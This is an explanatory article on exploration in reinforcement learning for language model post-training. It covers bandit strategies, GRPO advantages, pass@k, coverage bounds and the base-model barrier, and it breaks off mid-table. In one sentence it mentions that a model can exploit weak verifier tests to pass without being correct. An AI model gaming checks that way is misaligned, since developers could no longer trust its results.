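# Exploration in reinforcement learning for language model post-training

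## Exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning after pre-training

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pre-training, developers train the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training then makes the model more useful. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to a problem, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

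Exploration determines which answers the model tries. In supervised training, the model can learn from solutions that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, as *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) points out, the model generates all of its own training data, including both right and wrong answers. If it never generates a good solution, that solution earns no score, and no update can directly strengthen it.

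### The slot-machine problem

The choice between trying new things and repeating what has worked is much older than language models. Textbooks usually introduce it with a gambler in front of several slot machines, or "arms". Each arm pays out with its own fixed probability, which the gambler can learn only by playing.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a version with three arms. The player has won 600 of 1,000 pulls on arm 1, 400 of 1,000 on arm 2, and two of only five on arm 3, so the estimated win rates are about 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. A greedy player, who always pulls the arm with the highest estimate, will pull arm 1 more or less forever. Ignoring arm 2 is sensible, since after 1,000 pulls there is almost no chance that it is better than arm 1. But five pulls are too few to estimate arm 3's win rate reliably. Its true rate could well be above 0.6,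 and the greedy player will never pull it enough to find out.

Pulling arm 1 is exploitation, because the player uses what they already know. Pulling arm 3 is exploration, because it gives the player information that could improve every later pull, even though current estimates predict an average of 0.2 fewer wins per pull than with arm 1.

The simplest way to explore is to act at random occasionally. An "epsilon-greedy" player usually pulls the best-looking arm but, with a small probability epsilon, pulls a random one, so it explores the hopeless arm 2 as often as the promising arm 3. Optimism about uncertain actions works better. The player adds a bonus to each arm's estimate, which *ReversedQ* (2026) describes as decaying as the uncertainty goes away. Posterior sampling (Thompson sampling) dates from 1933. The player uses its current beliefs to draw a plausible win rate for each arm, then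 pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the example, this method picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each arm is the best. Novelty bonuses give the learner extra reward for reaching situations that it has rarely met or cannot yet predict.

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes an old distinction between undirected methods, which rely on chance alone, and directed methods, which use what the learner knows about where it has been. Standard language model training is undirected because it explores by sampling tokens at random from the model's own probabilities.

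### One step of training

Most research on exploration concerns training with a verifiable reward, a score from an automatic check such as whether the final answer matches or the tests pass. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces it with a checking function. A checking function is harder to exploit than a reward model, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a program can still exploit weak tests and pass without being correct.

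*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a reinforcement learning run that turned a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each step, the model wrote 16 complete answers, or rollouts, to each of 32 questions. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or twice that late in the run. A rule-based checker compared the final answer with the known one or, for code, ran it against test cases. A second rule gave credit for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags.

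The scores then have to become a direction for the update. A raw score of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy problem nearly every rollout earns it. What matters is the advantage, how much better or worse a rollout scored than the average for comparison. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second large network to predict that average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the average from the other rollouts for the same problem:

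$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage in units of the group's spread.

The update itself follows a rule that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, reduces to two factors. With the advantage as the measure of how good an action was, it reads:

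$$\Delta\theta \propto A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $a_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $s_t$ for all the text before it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a function that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make $a_t$ more likely given $s_t$. The advantage scales this update, and a negative advantage reverses it. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when the final answer is correct, a mistaken step is weighted the same as the step that corrected it. The full objective also clips the update where a token's probability has already changed too much, and adds a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model.

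In a group of eight rollouts with one success, which scores 1, and seven failures, which score 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The success gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx -0.38$. The advantages sum to exactly zero, as they do in any group; *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) lists this among the basic properties of the method.

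*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the advantage of a successful rollout as the square root of failures over successes. In a group of eight, this is $\sqrt{7}$ with one success, 1 with four, and 0.38 with seven. So once GRPO samples a lone success, it weights that success seven times as heavily as each success in a group where only one rollout failed.

It is debatable whether a rare success should get this much weight. When a group contains only one success, the update has a single positive example, so that trajectory's accidental features are not averaged out. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally that the signal-to-noise ratio improves with each additional success. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) omits the division by the standard deviation because it makes the advantage of a correct rollout grow without limit as the success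 rate approaches zero. Without that division, a group of eight with one success gives an advantage of +0.875 to the correct rollout and −0.125 to each of the others.

### When a group teaches nothing

If all eight rollouts fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight succeed. In both cases the standard deviation is also zero, so implementations either set the advantage to zero by rule or add a tiny constant to the denominator.

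Little is lost when every rollout in a group is correct, since the model has little left to learn from that problem. All-wrong groups matter more because they come from the problems where improvement would be most valuable. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls the set of these problems the dead zone. It results from sparse reward, which is given only at the end of a rollout and only for full success, so a rollout with an algebra error in its last line scores the same as gibberish.

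How often this happens depends on the success rate $p$, the chance that a single rollout solves the problem. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^8$. The table gives this chance for 8 rollouts, 16 (as in the R1-Zero run), and 64 (as in the DeepSeekMath experiments).

| Success rate $p$ | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
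| 0.2 | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

When successes are rare, doubling the number of rollouts in a group only about doubles the chance of sampling one. The R1-Zero run passed through its questions 1.6 times, so each question came up once or twice. A question with a success rate of $p = 0.001$ would most likely have contributed nothing, unless training on other questions raised that rate in the meantime.

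Problems of intermediate difficulty are the useful ones. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that when $p$, the model's success rate per try, is between 0.2 and 0.8, at least 83.2% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) examines models that had too much supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The worst checkpoint solved 2% of its problems per try, which implies that about 85% of groups of eight carried no signal if all problems were equally hard. If some problems were easier than others, with the same 2% average, the share of groups without a signal would be higher.

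### Measuring success and variety

The chance of at least one success in several tries is also a standard yardstick in this field, under the name pass@k. For one problem with success rate $p$ it is $1 - (1-p)^k$, so the columns of the table are pass@8, pass@16 and pass@64. On a benchmark nobody knows $p$, and researchers have to estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw $n$ answers per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

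$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With eight answers, one of them correct, and $k = 4$, half of the sets leave out the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5. Plugging the observed rate of 1/8 into the simpler formula gives 0.41, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Their model Codex, an early code-writing system from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

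The main control over how varied the samples are is the sampling temperature, $\tau$. At each position the network gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_v$, and the probability of choosing that token is

$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 2. It picks the higher-scoring token 98% of the time at temperature 0.5, 88% at temperature 1, and 73% at temperature 2. The best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a hundred near-copies of one answer are little more likely to include a correct one than a single attempt. DeepSeek sampled at temperature 1 to train R1-Zero but lowered it to 0.7 in a later stage of training R1, because higher values produced incoherent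 text.

Temperature is a setting. Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token actually are:

$$H(s) = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s)\,\log \pi(v \mid s)$$

Token entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and $\log 2$, about 0.69, when two tokens are equally likely. If one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.06, and eight rollouts that reach this point will nearly always all continue with the same token. Token entropy often falls during training, at worst to near zero, and researchers call this fall entropy collapse.

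### How the setting differs from classical reinforcement learning

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this training in the terms of classical reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer.

The action space, the set of choices at each step, is then the whole vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models. Two tokens in a row already allow about 16 billion combinations, and a reasoning rollout can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The model therefore cannot try every sequence once, as the gambler could with three arms.

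The starting policy makes the search possible. Amin and colleagues describe the usual learner as one that begins with no knowledge of its task. A language model that began that way would produce random tokens and never receive a reward. Pre-training concentrates probability on sensible text, and DeepSeek-V3-Base already got 15.6% of answers right on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, before any reinforcement learning. The score rose to 77.9% by the end of the run. Pre-training also limits the search, because the rollouts come from wherever the base model puts its probability. The share of that probability that falls on good answers is called coverage.

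Each action a language model takes adds one token to the text, so the transitions are known and deterministic, and all the randomness comes from the policy. In a maze or a video game, the learner has to find out what its actions do. A language model that calls outside tools is an exception, since it does not choose their replies. In either case, the model does not know at first which texts earn the reward, and it has to learn this from one number per answer, with no reward for intermediate steps.

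The gambler loses money on a bad exploratory pull because every pull counts towards the total. In post-training, the quality of the final model matters, not the total score of the training rollouts, so a failed rollout loses only computing time. Exploration and exploitation still conflict, though, because each update moves probability towards answers that have already succeeded, and the updated model generates the next group of rollouts.

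Exploitation in this setting means making the model more reliable at things it can already do some of the time, which raises pass@1. Exploration should produce successes on problems the model now almost never solves. *SPS* (2026) defines exploration as raising the probability of correct reasoning outside the region the base model favours, so that the set of solvable problems grows. It measures this by pass@k at a fairly large $k$. With enough tries, however, bad reasoning will produce a right answer by chance, so *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of $k$ between 2 and 32.

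Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's pass@1 without improving its pass@$k$ at large $k$. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that GRPO raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 10.2% to 25.1% on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics questions. Pass@256 went from 69.1% to 68.3%. A $k$ of 256 is far above the recommended range, and lucky guesses may account for part of both pass@256 scores, but on these figures the training made the model more reliable without increasing the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts.

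## Where exploration happens in training

A reinforcement learning run samples its rollouts from a distribution that earlier training has largely shaped, so choices developers made long before the run limit what it can find. Jiang (2025), in *The Era of Exploration*, calls all of these choices exploration. In this broad sense, exploration means deciding which data a learner will see, whether a person collects documents or a model samples tokens. This decision arises in at least five places.

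| Place | What varies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Which documents the model reads, and in what mix | The correct next token at every position |
| Later supervised stages | Which worked solutions the model copies, and how many per problem | The correct next token at every position of each solution |
| Choice of problems | Which questions enter the reinforcement learning run | The share of rollouts that succeed on each question |
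| Sampling of rollouts | The tokens of each answer, through temperature and chance | One score per answer |
| Inside one long answer | Attempts, checks and corrections | The model's own checks as it writes, then one score at the end |

Feedback is richest in pre-training, because the document supplies the correct next token even where the model had given it almost no probability. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, make the contrast with reinforcement learning exact by rewriting next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The model samples a token $a_t$, and if it matches the document's token $x_t$, the reward is

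$$r(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Training on text is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the model samples each token and earns a reward only if it matches the text. That reward is 1 divided by the token's probability, so a less likely token is sampled less often but earns proportionally more, and the two effects cancel. With a verifiable reward, a correct answer scores 1 however rare it is, so under the plain policy gradient the expected update towards it shrinks with its probability. If the model produces an answer once in a million tries, the update is on average a million times smaller than if the model had trained on the text of that answer.

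Supervised training on worked solutions keeps the advantage of pre-training, but only for problems that a person or a stronger model has already solved.

### Exploration paid for in advance

Small models often gain a great deal from distillation, which means training on text that a larger model wrote. Some researchers conclude that good reasoning does not require a large model, but Jiang asks why the small model then needs the larger one's text. Jiang's answer is that pre-training uses vast amounts of computing on varied text to produce a sampling distribution in which correct continuations are already likely. Jiang calls this upfront computation an "exploration tax". Distillation then lets a small model benefit from the large model's pre-training. Jiang doubts the rival explanation that the reinforcement learning objective works badly in small networks, because most successes of reinforcement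 learning before language models used very small networks.

To show what exploration costs without the tax, Jiang cites a lower bound by Dann and Brunskill (2015). It applies to tabular reinforcement learning, where one could list every situation and every action in a table. A learner with no prior knowledge needs a number of episodes of at least the order of

$$\frac{S A H^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, and $\epsilon$ how far the learner may fall short of the best possible policy. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 4 million episodes, up to a constant factor. For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 and answers only two tokens long, the formula already gives more than 6 trillion, because every possible beginning of a text is a separate state.

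The bound does not apply exactly to language models, because it covers learners that must also find out what their actions do, while each action in a language model is known to add a token. But the conclusion still holds. If only one text of $N$ tokens is correct and the vocabulary has $k$ tokens, a model that samples tokens uniformly produces it with probability $k^{-N}$.

Jiang then divides exploration along two axes. World sampling is the choice of where to learn, meaning which documents in pre-training and which problems or environments in reinforcement learning. Path sampling is the choice of how to gather data on a given problem, for example by sampling at random, searching a tree of partial answers, or following curiosity. Pre-training involves almost no path sampling, since one pass over a document exposes everything in it. In reinforcement learning, each rollout reveals only a small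 part of the problem, so computing power has to be divided between the two axes. A run learns nothing useful from a problem if it uses too little computing power on it, and overfits if it uses all of it on a few problems.

Path sampling has a clear aim, to reduce the learner's uncertainty, but the methods that do this well take too much compute to run exactly on a language model. Jiang doubts that world sampling has any such single aim and expects designing environments to become as much a craft as selecting pre-training data.

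Most of the evidence that better path sampling would help comes from outside language models. On Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, Jiang and co-authors doubled an algorithm's performance on unseen levels by changing only how it explored. Jiang concedes that there are few successes of this kind with language models, and that the reason could be difficulty, cost or lack of effort.

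### Trial and correction inside one answer

The model cannot use what it learns from one rollout in another until the next update, but within a single long answer it can make several attempts, each taking account of the earlier ones. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this in-context exploration. The model proposes a solution, checks it, and tries something else if the check fails, before giving a final answer. This doesn't change the parameters, so the model can also search this way after training, when no external checker is available.

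The search only helps if the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Setlur and colleagues call this difference the verification-generation gap and explain its role with a simple probability model. Suppose each attempt fails with probability $p$, attempts are independent, and the language model always recognises a correct one. The chance that all $k$ attempts fail is then $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$, all ten attempts fail 35% of the time, and all twenty fail 12% of the time. If the language model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, extra attempts help little, and it can only improve by making its first guess better.

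The researchers tested the idea on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, with two tasks. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and checking an equation is much easier than finding one. Answers grew longer during training, and accuracy kept rising when the model could write 8 to 16 times as many tokens as in training. In multi-digit multiplication, the model had little ability to check its work, and allowing 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on multiplication examples that included checking steps, its answers grew longer and the extra tokens helped, as in Countdown. This fits the theory, although the examples came from a stronger model and may have taught the model to multiply better as well as to check its work.

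Reinforcement learning encourages this behaviour largely by penalising wrong answers. When a rollout ends with a wrong answer, the update lowers the probability of every token in it, including the token that ends the text. Some of that probability moves to tokens that continue the text, such as "Wait" followed by another check. If the longer answer is correct, the next update reinforces continuing. To isolate the effect of the negative updates, Setlur and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that ignored all rollouts with a negative advantage. Without those updates, the number of attempts per answer levelled off in Countdown, the model tried fewer distinct equations as training went on, and token entropy collapsed.

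The limit on answer length during training also matters. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, training on easy mathematics problems penalized long searches that would have succeeded with more tokens, and the model learned to stop early. With a limit of 16,000, the updates became noisy, and the model did worse at that length than one trained with a limit of 8,000. The full recipe therefore raised the limit and the difficulty of the problems together. It improved Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, from 35.5% to 43.8% per try on the 2025 AIME competition, and from 65.2% to 67.2% with 32 tries. The second gain is less than one of the competition's 30 problems, so the model mostly learned to reach known solutions more often within a single answer.

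### What coverage makes affordable

Both kinds of search, across rollouts and inside one answer, draw on the base model's probabilities. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study how good those probabilities have to be. Their learner can only sample answers to a prompt from the model and request rewards for answers it has sampled. The number of reward requests measures how much feedback the learner needs, and the number of samples is a stand-in for computing time.

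The learner's target is $\pi^\star_\beta$, the policy with the best trade-off between high reward and staying close to the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. How well the base model covers this target is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A low ratio of the target policy's probability to the base model's means good coverage. If the target policy gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it one in a million, the ratio is 500,000, which is roughly how many answers one would have to sample from the base model to find it.

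Their main theorem says that no algorithm in this framework can avoid this cost. Unless the learner asks for the reward of a sizeable share of all possible answers, the number of samples it needs in the worst case is at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{ C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta} \right\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward. The second term is there because a high price on moving away keeps the target close to the base model. The proof hides a single good answer where the base model gives it little probability. The learner can search blindly through the possible parameter settings for one that makes the answer likely, which takes a time exponential in the number of dimensions. Or it can keep sampling from the base model until the answer appears.

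Algorithms that deliberately seek out informative answers can learn from few rewards even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run them quickly. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and comes within a polynomial factor of the lower bound on samples. It draws many answers from the base model and requests rewards only for those that differ enough from what it has already scored. Exploration can therefore reduce the amount of scoring, which is valuable when experts grade the answers, but it can't reduce sampling below the lower bound. In RLVR, an automatic check usually takes little compute and most of the compute goes to generating answers, so the lower bound applies to the larger share.

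Foster and colleagues also show that changing only the training objective, for example by adding an exploration bonus, cannot match SpannerSampling's guarantees in polynomial time. SpannerSampling does extra sampling and filtering each time it produces an answer, which lets it use policies that the model's parameters alone could not express.

Exploring in smaller units can reduce the computation needed. $C_{\text{cov}}$ compares the target policy with the base model over whole answers, where small per-token differences multiply. If the target policy makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as the base model does, the ratio is 2 at each token but $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, for the full sequence. Foster and colleagues show that a learner can replace sequence-level coverage with a token-level counterpart if it can return to a partial answer and try different continuations. Their result also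 assumes that a model that writes token by token can represent the target policy. The usual RLVR run instead samples complete answers from the beginning and scores them at the end, so the computation it needs still depends on sequence-level coverage.

### The base model barrier

A worst-case ratio says little about a typical set of problems, where the base model does well on many and fails on some. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work with the whole range. For each problem $x$ they take the probability that the base model $q$ writes the correct answer $y^*(x)$, and they define the likelihood quantile

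$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\left\{\alpha \in [0,1] : \mathbb{P}_x\big(q(y^*(x) \mid x) \le \alpha\big) \le \varepsilon\right\}$$

This quantity is the base model's lowest probability of solving a problem, after excluding the fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems it is least likely to solve.

Suppose a base model's chance of solving a problem is above 0.01 for 95% of problems and one in a billion for the other 5%. A developer who will accept an error of 10% can ignore the hard 5%, and the 0.10 quantile of the success probability is at least 0.01. Reaching an error of 2% requires solving some of those problems, and the 0.02 quantile is about one in a billion.

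Up to logarithmic factors, the number of reward queries needed to reach an expected error of $\varepsilon$ is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

and blind guessing caps the first term at $k^N$. In the example, moving the goal from 10% to 2% raises $1/\mathcal{Q}_q$ from at most 100 to about a billion. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no cleverer algorithm that gets the same feedback does substantially better.

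The result depends on strong assumptions. Each problem has exactly one correct text of $N$ tokens, and the reward is 1 only if the model reproduces all of it. Training changes only the network's last layer, which is linear. The problems must also be separable with a margin $\gamma$, meaning that some choice of weights for that layer, scaled to length 1, scores every correct next token at least $\gamma$ higher than any alternative, provided the text so far is correct.

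A second theorem limits how much reinforcement learning can gain from raising the quantile through more pre-training. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, there are problem distributions on which every pre-training algorithm leaves $\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)$ at $k^{-N}$ or below, which is no better than uniform guessing. With many more examples, ordinary pre-training already reaches an error of about $\varepsilon$ without reinforcement learning. So in the worst case, reinforcement learning on final answers is either impractical or adds little. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier. Policy gradient methods still work efficiently on problems that the base model already solves with reasonable probability.

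Feedback on each step removes the barrier. If a checker reports after every token whether the text is still correct, the model needs only a fair chance of producing the right next token. The relevant quantile then depends on the probability of the least likely token in each correct answer, instead of the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Even for uniform guessing, this quantile is $1/k$. The worst-case number of queries falls from the order of $k^N$ to the order of $Nk$. With a vocabulary of $k = 32$ tokens and answers of $N = 128$ tokens, it falls from about $10^{192}$ to about 4,000, before the factor for the margin.

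In an experiment with these sizes, the inputs clustered around 32 centres, and after pre-training the model gave the correct answer a probability below $10^{-12}$ at four of them. All four stayed at zero after about four million rollouts with a reward for the complete answer. With a reward for each token, the average probability of the correct answer at these four centres rose.

In a test for the same pattern in real models, Qwen3-8B and its base model each answered 500 mathematics problems 64 times. The post-trained model had the higher quantile over most of the range, but both quantiles were zero at the hard end. This is weak support, because 64 samples will usually include no correct answer when the success rate is as low as one in a thousand.

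The barrier's relevance to practical training depends mainly on the assumption that only one text is correct. A mathematics checker accepts any derivation that ends in the right number, so the chance of success is the sum of the chances of all such derivations, which can be far larger than the chance of any one. The exponential figures are therefore too pessimistic for most real problems. Even without that assumption, training still depends on the base model's success rate, because a run that never samples a success gets no direct signal from the problem.

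This appears to conflict with the finding by Foster and colleagues that coverage is unnecessary if one counts only the number of reward evaluations. The difference is in how much information a failed answer provides. In their setting, the reward depends linearly on known features of the answer, so the score of a mediocre answer helps to locate a better one. With an all-or-nothing reward, a score of 0 rules out one answer and provides almost no information about the others. Hard problems in RLVR are closer to the second case.

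### Reinforcement learning at different points in pre-training

If coverage determines how much sampling exploration takes, reinforcement learning should work only once pre-training has made success reasonably common. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and ran GRPO from each checkpoint saved along the way.

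On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, reinforcement learning helped very early in pre-training, but not reliably at first. After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, the checkpoint solved about 2% of problems per try, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone matched the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, without using worked solutions. Between those two points, some runs failed to improve depending on the random seed, and the reported scores exclude these runs.

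Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH benchmark, so Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model four times as large, pre-trained on the same data, scored higher before and after reinforcement learning but gained no more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pre-training produced a much larger gain. Those tokens also made pre-training a fifth longer, so the larger gain could come from their content, their number, or both. Using more rollouts per problem did not change the final result.

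The supervised stage gave the most direct evidence that varied solutions help. The training set had an average of 23 solutions per problem. Supervised training alone beat reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 tries when the model learned from all of them, but not when it learned from only one per problem. Training on outside solutions can make the model more likely to use approaches that its own rollouts would rarely reach.

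*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a much less optimistic picture of early checkpoints. Its 8-billion-parameter models began to link two facts without writing out the intermediate step only after a trillion tokens, even in the simplest case. Fine-tuning the whole network afterwards did not supply the missing skills unless it lasted about as long as pre-training. These findings favor mixing reasoning examples into pre-training from an early stage. They are compatible with the results of Bansal and colleagues, who used a corpus with 20% mathematics and tested problems that the model could solve in written steps, so their early checkpoints already had some of the right skills.

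Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the relationship more precisely by using chess, where a puzzle has one best move at each turn and a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran GRPO on puzzles with a reward only for a complete solution. Within the range they tested, this equation described the success rate per try:

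$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error at the end of pre-training, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pre-training tokens, and $C$ is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of computing power. The function $f$ gives the level the model reaches at $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the improvement for every tenfold increase in $C$.

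Pre-training affected both the level models reached after reinforcement learning and how fast they improved. Models with lower prediction error reached a higher level, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pre-trained on more tokens improved faster, and the number of parameters mattered less, as Bansal and colleagues also found. A version of the experiment with mathematics text and a 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern between 10 and 200 billion tokens, although all of its checkpoints came from a single pre-training run.

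The equation can also guide how to divide computing power between pre-training and reinforcement learning. When computing power was limited, Shen and colleagues got the best results by using nearly all of it for pre-training. As the total grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. These figures are for success in one try. For success in 16 tries, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models, and using the same computing power for more pre-training often worked better.

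The chess experiments also showed how training shifted probability between moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. The paper calls the rise of these unlikely correct moves "tail discovery", but 5% is a high threshold for the tail. A move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in 16 samples about half the time, so ordinary sampling could already find many of these moves. The models also searched within their answers by writing out possible continuations of the game. Training made this search wider and improved the moves it considered, but hardly deepened it, and lines longer than five moves remained difficult.

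### Precise or varied pre-training

Since exploration needs variety, one might expect a model with a flatter distribution over tokens to be a better starting point. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing the reward in their version of next-token prediction. For the correct token it becomes

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{\pi}\right)^{(1-\pi)^{\beta}}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. Setting $\beta = 0$ restores standard pre-training. A negative $\beta$ increases the reward and concentrates probability on the correct token, while a positive one leaves more for the alternatives. For a token with $\pi = 0.5$, the reward is 2 in standard training, 2.28 with $\beta = -0.25$, and 1.63 with $\beta = 0.5$. Two further settings left that reward alone and changed the treatment of wrong tokens. One penalised those outside the model's 100 most likely choices, and the other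 gave a small reward to those inside.

They pre-trained models on 500 billion tokens under each setting, continued with 100 billion tokens that contained more reasoning, and then ran GRPO on mathematics for 1,000 steps. The table gives the final averages over six benchmarks for models with 10 and 20 billion parameters.

| Pre-training objective | 10B, per try | 10B, pass@64 | 20B, per try | 20B, pass@64 |
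|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.4% | 47.5% | 34.8% | 65.6% |
| Concentrated ($\beta = -0.25$) | 16.2% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 67.5% |
| Flatter ($\beta = 0.5$) | 14.5% | 49.6% | 32.4% | 68.0% |
| Unlikely tokens penalised | 16.5% | 49.9% | 36.0% | 67.6% |
| Likely alternatives rewarded | 14.7% | 49.4% | 34.1% | 64.6% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that precision gives reinforcement learning a better space to explore. Their results for accuracy per try support this at both model sizes. The results for pass@64, which is closer to what exploration should improve, are less clear. The flatter objective has the highest score for the larger model, but its lead of half a point is smaller than the usual change from one checkpoint to the next. The results do count against the idea that more randomness in pre-training is enough. A flatter distribution gives more probability to bad continuations as well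 as good ones, and coverage counts only the good ones. The extra variety also did not last. In the models with the flatter objective, token entropy collapsed early in reinforcement learning and answers became much shorter, while the models that had learned to avoid unlikely tokens kept a steadier entropy and gradually wrote longer answers.

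## Why varying one token at a time searches poorly

Adding randomness during sampling has the same drawback as flattening the distribution in pre-training. Rollouts for one problem share a prompt and a policy, so they differ only in the random draws the model makes for each token. The model may draw a token such as "Suppose", which makes some continuations more likely than others, but it never draws a whole method, such as proof by induction, and then keeps to it.

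Success usually depends on a few decisions that each govern many tokens, such as which variable to eliminate or which cases to treat separately. The other tokens carry out those decisions, and the model only has to avoid mistakes in them. Adding randomness to every token makes both unusual decisions and mistakes more likely.

### Six decisions and a thousand routine tokens

An invented example shows how the two effects can cancel. A solution needs six right decisions, each of which the model makes with probability 0.1, and 1,000 routine tokens, each right with probability 0.999. The chance that one rollout gets everything right is

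$$0.1^6 \times 0.999^{1000} \approx 10^{-6} \times 0.368 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 1 in 2.7 million. Now suppose that a higher temperature doubles the chance of each right decision to 0.2 but lowers the chance of each right routine token to 0.995.

| Temperature | All six decisions right | All routine tokens right | Whole solution right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in a million | 37% | 1 in 2.7 million |
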